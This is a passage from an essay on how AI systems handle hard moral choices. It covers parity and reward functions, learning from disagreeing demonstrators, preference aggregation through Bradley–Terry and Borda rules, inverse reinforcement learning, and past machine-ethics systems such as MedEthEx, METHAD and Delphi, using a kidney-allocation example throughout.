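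These explanations can lead to different advice. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that tossing a coin is always permissible in itself when options are uncertain, incomparable or vaguely ranked, but never when they are on a par. This seems too strict for small choices. Wang thinks it is fine to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if neither is better and they are not equal. Deciding who gets the kidney is more serious, but a lottery might be justified there because it gives both patients a chance, rather than because of how their claims compare.

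### What a single reward function gets wrong

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) uses parity to argue that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Machine learning typically works by maximising or minimising a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, so no reward function can represent parity.

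Goodman also applies this to inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make people's choices good ones. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, the method infers that she likes pie at least as much, although she may have found them on a par. Wang adds that a person who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. The booking looks the same in all three cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers usually make the problem worse by forcing people to state a preference during data collection.

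*The Specification Trap* draws a conclusion like Goodman's directly from Berlin's pluralism, but this skips a step, because two things can lack a common unit and still have a clear ranking. As Chang points out, no unit measures both a lifetime's achievement and a slice of apple pie, but the achievement contributes more to a good life. A reward function can represent any complete and consistent ranking of a finite list of options, since the numbers only have to be in the right order. It can't represent a ranking with gaps, and the small-improvement argument is meant to show that some rankings have them.

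Goodman's main example has a similar weakness. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman concludes that certain conceptions of fairness are on a par. But two definitions can be incompatible even when one is better, at least for hiring.

Suppose, however, that the kidney case really is a hard choice, where neither patient's claim is better but the two are not equal. A single reward function whose weights slightly favour A would give A the kidney, which is an acceptable choice. But it would wrongly treat A's claim as stronger, and a hospital that relied on it would wrongly tell B that A had the stronger claim. If the hospital used the same weights in thousands of close cases, patients like A would get the kidney every time, although patients like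 B had claims that were no worse.

### Programs that return more than one answer

A program can compare choices on several measures without combining them into one number. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. They recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, and how far the organs travelled. Their method eliminated policies that did worse than another in some respect and better in none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest, which engineers call the Pareto set.

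Pareto sets include too many options. In the kidney case, a patient who would gain one day of life but had waited six years and a day would belong in the set, because nobody else had waited as long. The set also doesn't distinguish exact ties from hard choices, since it includes both patients either way.

Wang therefore suggests giving a system several reward functions, each with slightly different but defensible weights, and letting it rank one option above another only when all of them agree. Suppose the official thinks that a year of waiting should count for at least one year of life and at most three. With *g* set to 1, the scores are:

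| Weight of a year of waiting (*t*) | A | A with six extra months | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | 20.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 21 | 21.5 | 26 |

A wins in the top row and B in the bottom row, so the program reports a hard choice. Six extra months improve A's score in every row, but B still wins in the bottom one. A would need more than five extra years to win in all three rows. Two identical patients would tie in every row, so the program could report a real tie. The program thus uses simple arithmetic to reproduce the official's judgement, which no single formula could do.

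A simpler repair does not work. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) includes a model in which people are undecided whenever two options' scores are close enough. If the threshold is large enough that six months makes no difference when comparing A with B, it also makes no difference when comparing the improved A with the original A, even though the improved A is obviously better.

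Wang proposes the several-function design but did not build it. Somebody would still have to choose the limits of one and three, which create a sharp cut-off at a gain of 23 years, where a gradual change seems more realistic. The calculation would also be the same if one of the rows were correct and nobody knew which, so a program could flag a hard choice without establishing whether the explanation is parity, vagueness or ignorance. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded British project, led by Chang, on how AI systems should handle such choices. Chang told Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, that recognising them is "a necessary fix for alignment to be achieved".

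Someone who recognises a hard choice still has to resolve it. Chang thinks people can do this by committing themselves to one option. Someone who commits to philosophy over law gains a new reason to be a philosopher, and no machine can make that commitment for her. This is persuasive about careers but less so about kidneys, because B's treatment shouldn't depend on what sort of person the official wants to become. A hospital could instead commit to a policy, such as favouring the patient who has waited longer in close cases, and a program could apply it. Who should settle such cases is a separate question.

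If a case has several good answers, that counts against training a system to copy only one of them, but not against computation in general, because a program can return a set of acceptable acts or a partial ranking that leaves some pairs unranked.

### Offering people and machines a coin

McElfresh and colleagues tested what people do when they can decline to choose. They asked two groups 15 questions about pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient each time. The 62 people in the other group could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30%.

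If people chose the coin because they thought the patients were equal, counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient should have matched the results of the group that was forced to choose. But the more popular patient received 77% of the vote when counted this way, compared with 83% in the forced group. Leaving out the coin flips raised the 77% to 89%. So forced answers are a poor guide to what undecided people think. The experiment doesn't show that the patients were on a par, though, since people may also choose a coin because they don't want to play God.

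Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models released in 2024 and 2025 the option of flipping a coin to choose between patients. The models rarely took it, even when the researchers reworded it as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The researchers also trained four smaller models on the decisions of 132 people. Before training, these models never chose the coin flip. After training they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin flip.

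These models are now old, and the test was hard because two people who see the same patients may not both be undecided. But the results show that adding a third answer is much easier than teaching a system when to use it.

### Many good answers, and many bad ones

Several answers can be good without every answer being good. Peterson (2024), in *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of phone apps that tracked infections during the pandemic. Reasonable people disagreed about how to balance security against privacy, but it would have been unreasonable to give either no weight. Goodman makes a similar concession in a footnote, saying that there may be no obviously correct definition of fair hiring, but giving all the jobs to men is obviously incorrect.

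The kidney table also rules out some answers. Suppose a third patient, C, has waited one year and would gain four years of life. C scores 5, 6 and 7 in the three rows, far below A in each. The official cannot defend giving C the kidney by saying that values conflict, because every weighting he considers defensible puts A ahead. If a system chose C, its developers could detect the error without first deciding between A and B. Similarly, a chess position may have several winning moves and many losing ones.

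### What a justified choice can leave behind

Even an acceptable choice can leave someone with a legitimate complaint. A moral dilemma involves at least a conflict between moral requirements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*. In one of its examples, from Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. People should return what they borrow, but the danger of returning the weapon clearly matters more here.

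Sophie's choice is much worse. A guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will be killed, and says both will die if she refuses. She has equally strong reasons to save each child. A coin toss could pick a child as well as she could, but nobody would say it had solved her problem.

Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that an obligation can survive a justified decision not to act on it. Beliefs are different, since someone who thinks a shop is open gives up that belief on finding it closed. But suppose a woman breaks a promise to meet a friend because she has to take an injured stranger to hospital. She was right to go, but she still owes her friend an explanation and perhaps another afternoon, and her regret doesn't mean she chose badly.

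Immanuel Kant held that duties cannot really conflict. His followers can say that the promise did not bind her in an emergency, and that she should feel only sorrow about her friend's wasted afternoon. But a passer-by could feel the same sorrow, and it would be strange for them to apologise.

A score for the kidney decision does not record such a debt. Once A's total is higher than B's, B's six years of waiting have no further effect. Programmers could partly correct this by having the system record that B lost a close decision and raise B's priority for the next kidney. If no kidney arrives in the three years B has left, the hospital will still owe B's family an explanation, even though its choice was defensible.

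## Learning from people who choose differently

A hospital that cannot tell which of its surgeons is right about who should get the kidney could train software on demonstrations from all of them, both those who favour patient A and those who favour patient B. What the software learns depends on the training method, and some methods resolve the disagreement in ways that nobody chose.

### Copying the choices

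The most direct kind of imitation learning records what people did in each situation and trains a network to predict it. When the choice is a number, such as a steering angle, the usual training penalises the network by the square of its error. Suppose half the drivers who meet an obstacle swerve left, which counts as −1, and half swerve right, which counts as +1. A network that answers *a* has an average penalty of

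½(*a* + 1)² + ½(*a* − 1)² = *a*² + 1

This is smallest when *a* is 0, so the network learns to drive straight into the obstacle, which none of the drivers did.

*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) ran almost exactly this test on a robot arm, which had to push an object to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the way. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left around the obstacle and half went right. Direct copying failed in all 20 trials. A method that scored possible positions by their distance from the goal succeeded in 95% of them, because going left or right scored well, but going straight did not.

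The effect is milder on real roads. In *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023), a network trained on squared error had a swerve rate of 89% at three places where a side road branched off, compared with 33% to 66% for models that can represent several possible actions. But those models needed no fewer interventions overall, since few stretches of road offered a real choice.

Machado and Antonelo (2026) point out in *Diffusion-2BC* that both turns can be good driving, so such differences between drivers are not necessarily errors in the data. Their system starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action, so different noise can lead to a left or right turn.

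For a choice between two patients, a network can output probabilities. If half the surgeons choose A, the best-fitting output is 50% for A. This avoids the averaging problem, but it only reproduces the surgeons' split. If the hospital decides at random using these probabilities, it is running a lottery. If it always picks the patient with the higher probability, a majority of 51% decides every such case. And if some surgeons take bribes, their choices count towards the percentages like everyone else's.

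Mixing good demonstrators can also make a system worse. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, studied simulated robots that learn to place a nut on a peg. One person may move the arm across and then down, and another down and then across. A system trained on one skilled operator's demonstrations succeeded 38.7% of the time. More data from the same operator raised this to 54.3%, while data from the least compatible operator lowered it to 27.3%. (Some of that drop may reflect lesser skill, since the operators varied in quality.)

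The remedy was to show new demonstrators how the first operator worked, and to display a red signal whenever they worked differently. This does no harm if both ways of moving the arm are fine. But a hospital that trained its surgeons this way would get consistent data only because the first surgeon had decided the moral question for the others.

### What a comparison leaves out

To build a reward model, developers typically have people compare two answers at a time. The standard formula for turning the replies into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards for two options, the chance that someone picks A is

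1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If 55 of 100 people choose A, the formula fits when *r*(A) − *r*(B) equals ln(55/45), or about 0.20. This small gap would fairly describe 100 people who are nearly indifferent and lean slightly towards A. But the gap is also 0.20 if 55 people are certain that A should get the kidney and 45 are certain that B should.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, explains that no method can separate these two populations if each person makes only one comparison. Asking each person twice helps. If each person in the indifferent group has an independent 55% chance of choosing A each time, only about half (0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%) will give the same answer twice, while everyone in the divided group will. The survey reports that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types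 of voter under fairly mild conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result, in which people must rank at least three answers.

Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 students each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20 each gain 20 points, showing it produces a net gain of 320 points. But 80% of the comparisons go against showing it, so the chatbot is trained to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, reveal which option has the higher average benefit.

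### A third patient changes the result

We can now add a third patient, C (not the C of the earlier example), who is much like B but has a slightly weaker claim. C has waited five years and would gain seven more years of life. The 55 people who care most about years of life rank the patients A, B, C. The 45 who care most about waiting rank them B, C, A.

A majority of 55 to 45 prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. The Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, gives a different winner. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second:

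| | From the 55 | From the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. In this example, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The formula therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

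The error arises because the formula has one number per patient and cannot match all three percentages. Since A beats B and C by the same margin, B and C ought to have equal rewards, but everybody prefers B to C. In the best available compromise, each patient's predicted number of wins equals the actual number, as a short proof in the survey by Halpern and colleagues shows. B, for example, won 145 comparisons, 45 against A and 100 against C. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the rewards must rank the patients by their actual wins, which are the same as their Borda points.

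Adding C to the data turns A's 0.20 lead over B into a 0.53 lead for B, although nobody thinks that C has a better claim than B. The same reversal can happen when a language model generates many near-copies of one answer. One proposed fix gives less weight to options that resemble others, but somebody then has to specify how alike two options must be before their weight is reduced.

B's victory can be defended, because nobody ranks B last, whereas 45 people rank A last, and someone might reasonably want the option that fewest people object to. Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland options over ones that some people strongly support. The problem is that a developer may choose the Bradley–Terry formula for convenience and not notice that it brings this voting rule with it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that every objective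 for learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward that can take any value for each option. Real training departs from this, and the departures can change the winner:

- Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's answer. A wins both of its contests and comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that training also respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.
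- If the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, like the essay-grading formula, it can even contradict a unanimous vote. The survey describes a proof that in some cases everyone prefers one answer and the fitted formula still ranks another above it.

People who know the rule can also exploit it. If the 55 supporters of A pretend to rank the patients A, C, B, the totals become 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, and A wins.

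### Looking for the standard behind the choices

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the goals behind demonstrators' choices. Knowing those goals would be more useful than having a record of the choices, because a hospital could pursue the same goals for patients unlike any in the data.

People's aims are hard to infer from their behaviour because many aims fit the same behaviour. In the earlier scoring formula, each year of life gained counts for *g* and each year of waiting for *t*. A surgeon who gives the kidney to A shows only that *t* is at most 2*g*. If she also chooses a patient who has waited six years longer over one who would gain six more years of life, then *t* is at least *g*. Every value of *t* between *g* and 2*g* still fits both decisions.

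A reward function that rates all acts equally fits any expert's choices, since no choice could then be a mistake. Even more reward functions fit when decisions follow one another over time. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that raising the reward for one period and lowering it by a suitable amount for the next leaves the best long-term behaviour unchanged. So infinitely many reward functions fit any one expert.

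Rolland and colleagues show that observing two experts who work in different environments, or who differ in how heavily they discount the future, can reveal the reward function up to an added constant. They give an exact mathematical test for when this works. The method fails for any number of experts if some part of the situation develops entirely on its own, as the weather does. It also requires all the experts to pursue the same reward and to pursue it well.

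### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement that anyone perform well. Somebody first declares, for each demonstrator, an upper limit ε on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward function is feasible for her if

(best achievable total reward) − (her total reward) ≤ ε

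The method keeps only the reward functions that are feasible for every demonstrator. This joint feasible reward set is the intersection *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₖ of the demonstrators' individual sets.

A new demonstrator can never enlarge the set of remaining reward functions. She shrinks it exactly when her shortfall under at least one of them exceeds her limit. A careful demonstrator who enters situations nobody has shown before is therefore especially informative.

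Kim and colleagues then ask how badly the unobserved true expert could score under a reward function that remains in the set. They prove two limits on this error. The first covers the case where some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to the expert's. The error is then at most the distance between the two plus the mixture's average ε.

The other result is more surprising because it can hold even when no demonstrator is close to the expert. The demonstrators must vary enough that, for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one demonstrator's limit rules it out. The limits must also be nearly exact, since a very loose one rules out almost nothing.

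In a simulated maze on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The expert's shortfall under the learned reward averaged 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. With the comparison method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of these demonstrators walked past most of the shortcuts.

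Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on a small language model. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one arithmetic tool and made errors with the other four. The learned reward scored a fully correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The comparison method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% that a reward giving every answer the same score would get.

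Many reward functions usually remain, including the useless one that rates everything equally. Kim and colleagues choose the one that rates the demonstrators furthest above a baseline known to be much worse. A moral system might be able to do the same, with clearly bad choices as the baseline.

These results weaken Génova and colleagues' complaint about the lack of moral masters, because a system can sometimes learn a standard that none of its demonstrators fully meets. If one surgeon tends to overlook infections and another tends to overlook a patient's other illnesses, a system trained on both might do better than either.

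### Two flawless surgeons

Both recovery results assume that the true standard is compatible with every declared limit. This is fine in the maze, because everyone is trying to reach the same exit, but it is a problem when demonstrators disagree about the aim.

Suppose there is a single decision with two acts, giving the kidney to A or to B, and the rewards are scaled to add up to 1. One surgeon always chooses A and another always chooses B. The hospital considers both surgeons flawless, so it sets both limits to zero. The first surgeon's choices require *r*(A) ≥ *r*(B), and the second's require *r*(B) ≥ *r*(A). The only reward function that satisfies both conditions gives each act ½.

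In the scoring formula, this means that *t* must be exactly 2*g*. If the surgeons also disagree about the second case, where one patient would gain six more years and the other has waited six years longer, then *t* must also equal *g*. Both conditions hold only if *g* and *t* are zero, so the hospital's formula, which combines the judgements of two thoughtful people, gives no weight to years of life gained or time spent waiting.

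Neither surgeon believes this. The exact tie is also a poor way to represent parity, since any small improvement would break it.

Larger limits do not solve the problem. If the hospital sets both to 0.1, *r*(A) can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, so some of the remaining reward functions favour A and others favour B. Suppose the correct rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The surgeon who chooses B then falls short by 0.6, and the method can recover the correct rewards only if her limit is at least 0.6. But the hospital can know that she, and not her colleague, needs such a large limit only if it already knows that A has the better claim.

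Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who don't know the limits start with mild ones and tighten them while checking the system's performance on separate data. In the maze, performance can be measured by the length of a route, but any measure for the kidney decision would depend on somebody's moral judgement.

Mathematics can sometimes correct for imperfect demonstrators, provided they all fall short of the same standard. If they follow different standards, the method cannot determine which is correct. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *MORAL* that technical methods cannot by themselves decide which values an agent should have.

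### Methods that keep the disagreement

Some newer methods avoid merging everyone's views into one reward. Developers who use these methods still have to decide how the system should respond to disagreement and whose judgements determine whether it succeeds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to answer both questions explicitly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where people's comparisons conflict. They tested this method on data in which some raters had judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the system which standard each rater had used. The information available to the system explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined, so the method detected that something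 was dividing the raters.

They also used the ranges to make a reward model more cautious, by judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its scores. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One version of the model had preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of these prompts, and caution reduced this to 13.4% without making it worse at recognising helpful answers. The models are now old, but anyone using the method must still choose when to be this cautious. Judging by the lowest scores gives a small group of strong objectors something close to a veto. That seems right for instructions on building a weapon, but less clearly right for the kidney case, where either choice has many objectors.

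MORAL learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator, then weights these functions using someone's comparisons of outcomes. In one simulation, an agent could rescue six lost people or fight a fire. After 25 comparisons, it learned to save everyone before fighting the fire. But the comparisons came from a program that always preferred the outcome with more people saved, so whoever wrote that program set the priority. A hospital using this method would have to choose who makes the comparisons.

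Other systems combine people's judgements by voting. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes learning a reward model for each person and then combining the models' rankings, much as researchers did with answers to the Moral Machine survey. Somebody has to choose the voting rule, and as the example of the three patients shows, that choice can decide who gets the kidney.

Nash learning works directly with the pairwise percentages and looks for a way of answering that no alternative would beat in a majority vote. In the example with three patients, it always chooses A. If instead three equal groups ranked the patients A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, every patient would lose to another by two to one, and the method would give each a one-third chance. This handles circular votes well, but its users have to accept that 55 people should always prevail over 45.

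Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions so that the share of functions favouring each option matches the share of people who favour it. For the three patients, two functions are enough. One, with a weight of 55%, ranks them A, B, C, and the other, with a weight of 45%, ranks them B, C, A. They reproduce all three percentages, which the single reward could not. But the two functions need not correspond to real groups of people, because infinitely many mixtures of people would produce the same percentages.

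The paper suggests three ways to use such a collection. The system can present the different answers or combine them into a consensus, let a user select the reward function that suits them, or pick one at random according to the weights. For creative writing, any of these might work well. With one kidney, presenting both answers returns the decision to the official. Letting users select doesn't help, because A and B would select different functions and want the same kidney. Picking at random gives A a 55% chance and B 45%, so each patient's chance of treatment depends on how many of the people surveyed happened to favour patients like them.

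## Systems built from collected moral verdicts

Since the mid-2000s, researchers have built many systems meant to act or advise ethically. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues counted 48 in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), including systems that follow rules people wrote and systems that learn from examples. Anyone who builds a system that learns from examples has to choose whose verdicts to collect. The best-known projects used verdicts from ethicists, clinical ethics cases, the public and paid crowd workers. Today's language models can handle far more kinds of question than these systems could, but their developers still have to make the same choice.

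### Ethicists

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with a program based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. A user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, and how likely this was, and the program added up the results for each action. They moved on from this program because most ethicists think the theory gives wrong answers in some cases, such as allowing someone to kill one person to save five.

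Their next program, MedEthEx, dealt with a single dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scored both options on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and recorded which option was right. The program searched for a very general rule that fitted all the ethicist's verdicts. Four training cases gave it a rule that covered all 18 possible cases. Under this rule, the doctor should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

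Anderson and colleagues used rules because weights could not express the ethicist's verdicts. Two of their training cases show why. In one, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the doctor should accept this. In the other, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he no longer has cancer. Here the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind.

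| Case and option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic: accept (right) | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Antibiotic: try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Chemotherapy: try again (right) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Chemotherapy: accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the three duties have weights *h*, *d* and *r*. For the right option to score higher, 3*r* must exceed 4(*h* + *d*) in the antibiotic case, and *h* + *d* must exceed *r* in the chemotherapy case. Together these require 3*r* to exceed 4*r*, which is impossible if respecting autonomy has any positive weight. A weighted sum cannot meet the requirement that a fully autonomous refusal override the other duties however much is at stake.

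MedEthEx seems to show that part of ethics can be codified. But a clerk could not apply its rule without using judgement, because someone has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous. In another training case, a man refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and his doctor thinks he is refusing out of depression. Distinguishing his refusal from the religious patient's is probably the hardest part of the decision, and the ethicist did it before the program started.

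*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any subject for which ethicists can supply cases. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program flags the contradiction. The ethicist then has to correct a verdict, name a further feature that separates the cases, or score the existing features more finely. This consistency check is useful even to someone who does not intend to let a machine make any decisions.

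Five ethicists answered 28 questions as a test of the program's principles. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. However, 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

GenEth's driving principle shows how a rule can fit all its training cases and still go wrong. The system used six cases to learn when a car should take control from its driver. Under one clause of the resulting principle, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, with no exception for danger to people. Under another, an action is preferable if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian whom the car would hit if it took over and stayed in lane. The principle then ranks each action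 above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the principle, but someone has to think of the missing cases first.

The list of duties is also open to dispute. MedEthEx took its duties from medical ethics and ultimately from W. D. Ross. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends the rival view that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to bring about enough expected welfare. An ethicist who held that view would not list autonomy as a separate duty.

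Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Under this rule, a developer doesn't have to reconcile the conflicting verdicts of two conscientious surgeons, but also can't use the machine for the kidney case. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that not acting is also a moral choice. If the hospital waits for ethicists to agree, neither patient gets the kidney.

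### Clinical ethics cases

METHAD, a prototype from 2022, advised hospital staff on whether to go ahead with a treatment. Its developers trained it on cases from medical ethics textbooks and casebooks. Where a book gave no answer, the team's ethicists supplied the one they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely give. The developers rejected court rulings as training data because what is legal is not always ethical, and opinion surveys because a survey cannot include enough detail about each patient.

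For each case, a user answered 20 questions about matters such as life expectancy, quality of life and the patient's ability to decide. The answers fed into a small network whose nodes each had a label, such as "autonomy", so that ethicists could inspect how the nodes affected one another. The output was a number from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour. The developers trained the network by generating random sets of connection strengths, keeping those whose advice came closest to the recorded verdicts, and combining and varying them over many rounds.

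With only 69 cases, METHAD's decisions matched the ethicists' on 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of those it had not seen. It did worst when competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. Its scores for treating these patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many of the training cases, a large gain in life with few side effects had been a good reason to treat, and the network did not learn that a refusal can override that reason. The weighted sum in MedEthEx could not handle this dilemma either.

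The developers reduced the error by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive. They could do this because ethicists largely agree about such refusals, so the mistake was obvious. On a contested question, a similar mistake would have looked like a difference of opinion.

METHAD could not have chosen between the two kidney patients. Its developers found no agreement on how to distribute medical resources fairly, so they left justice out and had the system consider one patient at a time. The project page *METHAD*, from the Munich institute IEAI, now lists the work as finished.

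### The public

The Moral Machine survey collected about 40 million answers from the public. Visitors to its website saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die. The researchers wanted to learn how people judge such cases, but the answers could also train a system.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system to decide what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. They used about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million people to model each voter's preferences, then combined the models into one. When a car faces a new dilemma, the system uses the combined model to predict how the voters would rank the options, then applies a voting rule. The car would use the system only if it had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law did not settle what to do.

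They argue that this makes it possible to automate ethical decisions even though people don't agree on the correct principles. They also quote Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who hope that a combined system could be morally better than any individual because one person's odd mistakes would be outweighed by everyone else's views. That is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but combining views would not remove mistakes that most voters share.

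Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their system. The summary model gives each option an average appeal, with the same amount of random variation around each average. The option with the highest average then wins, or ties for first place, under almost any common voting rule, including the Borda count.

The voting rules agree in this system because the summary model has only one average for each option, which removes the kind of disagreement between voters that would make the rules diverge. The model therefore cannot represent the voters in the earlier example of three patients, in which majority voting and the Borda count chose different winners.

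A follow-up, *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), found that many well-known voting rules behave well in such systems. It left open how to stop people from lying about their preferences or voting several times, which is a serious gap for a survey on a public website.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes a method that learns how much priority people give to different types of kidney patient. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that 289 online workers compared eight simplified types, and the resulting weights were used only to break ties between plans that would treat equally many patients. They warn that even if 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, treating the young patient is not necessarily nine times as valuable. The kidney paper does not recommend using its weights in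 a real exchange, and it calls for input from patients, donors and surgeons first.

### Crowd workers

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a system that answered moral questions in ordinary language. The researchers trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by paid online workers. On examples it had not seen, Delphi gave the workers' answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. Small changes in wording could also change its answer. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

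The public sent Delphi more than four million queries and got many strange answers. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, cite a news report that Delphi justified sacrificing colonists to make a biological weapon if this created jobs. They also point out that Delphi mixed moral judgements with other kinds. It answered "you shouldn't" both to a Mormon drinking coffee and to a pregnant woman drinking coffee, although the first answer reflects a religious rule and the second is health advice.

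Talat and colleagues' main objection would apply even if Delphi made no such errors. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a description of what people think. But labelling a new situation "wrong" amounts to telling the user what not to do, which is a prescription. The 92.8% figure only measures how well Delphi predicts crowd workers' judgements. Talat and colleagues contrast this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was close to the true weight. Someone could check that average by weighing the ox, whereas an average moral opinion may just be a common prejudice. In some parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma.

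Replacing the moral verdict "it's rude" with "most American crowd workers would call this rude", a prediction that a survey can test, would answer part of this objection. There was a warning on Delphi's website not to use its answers as advice, but other researchers soon used Delphi to steer game-playing agents towards social norms. An agent that acts on a verdict is using it as a prescription, even if the verdict comes with such a warning.

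Jiang and colleagues draw a better reply from the philosopher John Rawls. He thought that ethics should start from people's considered judgements and correct them with principles of justice, moving back and forth until the two fit. On this view, Delphi supplies only the judgements, and principles of justice could overrule a popular prejudice, though somebody would still have to choose the principles. The philosopher Regina Rini is a co-author of the later version of their paper, and a journal version followed in 2025.

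Talat and colleagues also argue that automated verdicts prevent the debate through which moral views improve. This seems too strong, since a hospital's written policy also gives verdicts that it can't debate, and people can still challenge it. But they can do so because they know who adopted the policy and why. Delphi's verdicts came from thousands of people who had no control over how the system would combine their answers, and no one in particular took responsibility for the result.

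### Asking people how they decide

All these systems record which option people chose, or how they scored it, but leave out most of their reasoning. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and why.

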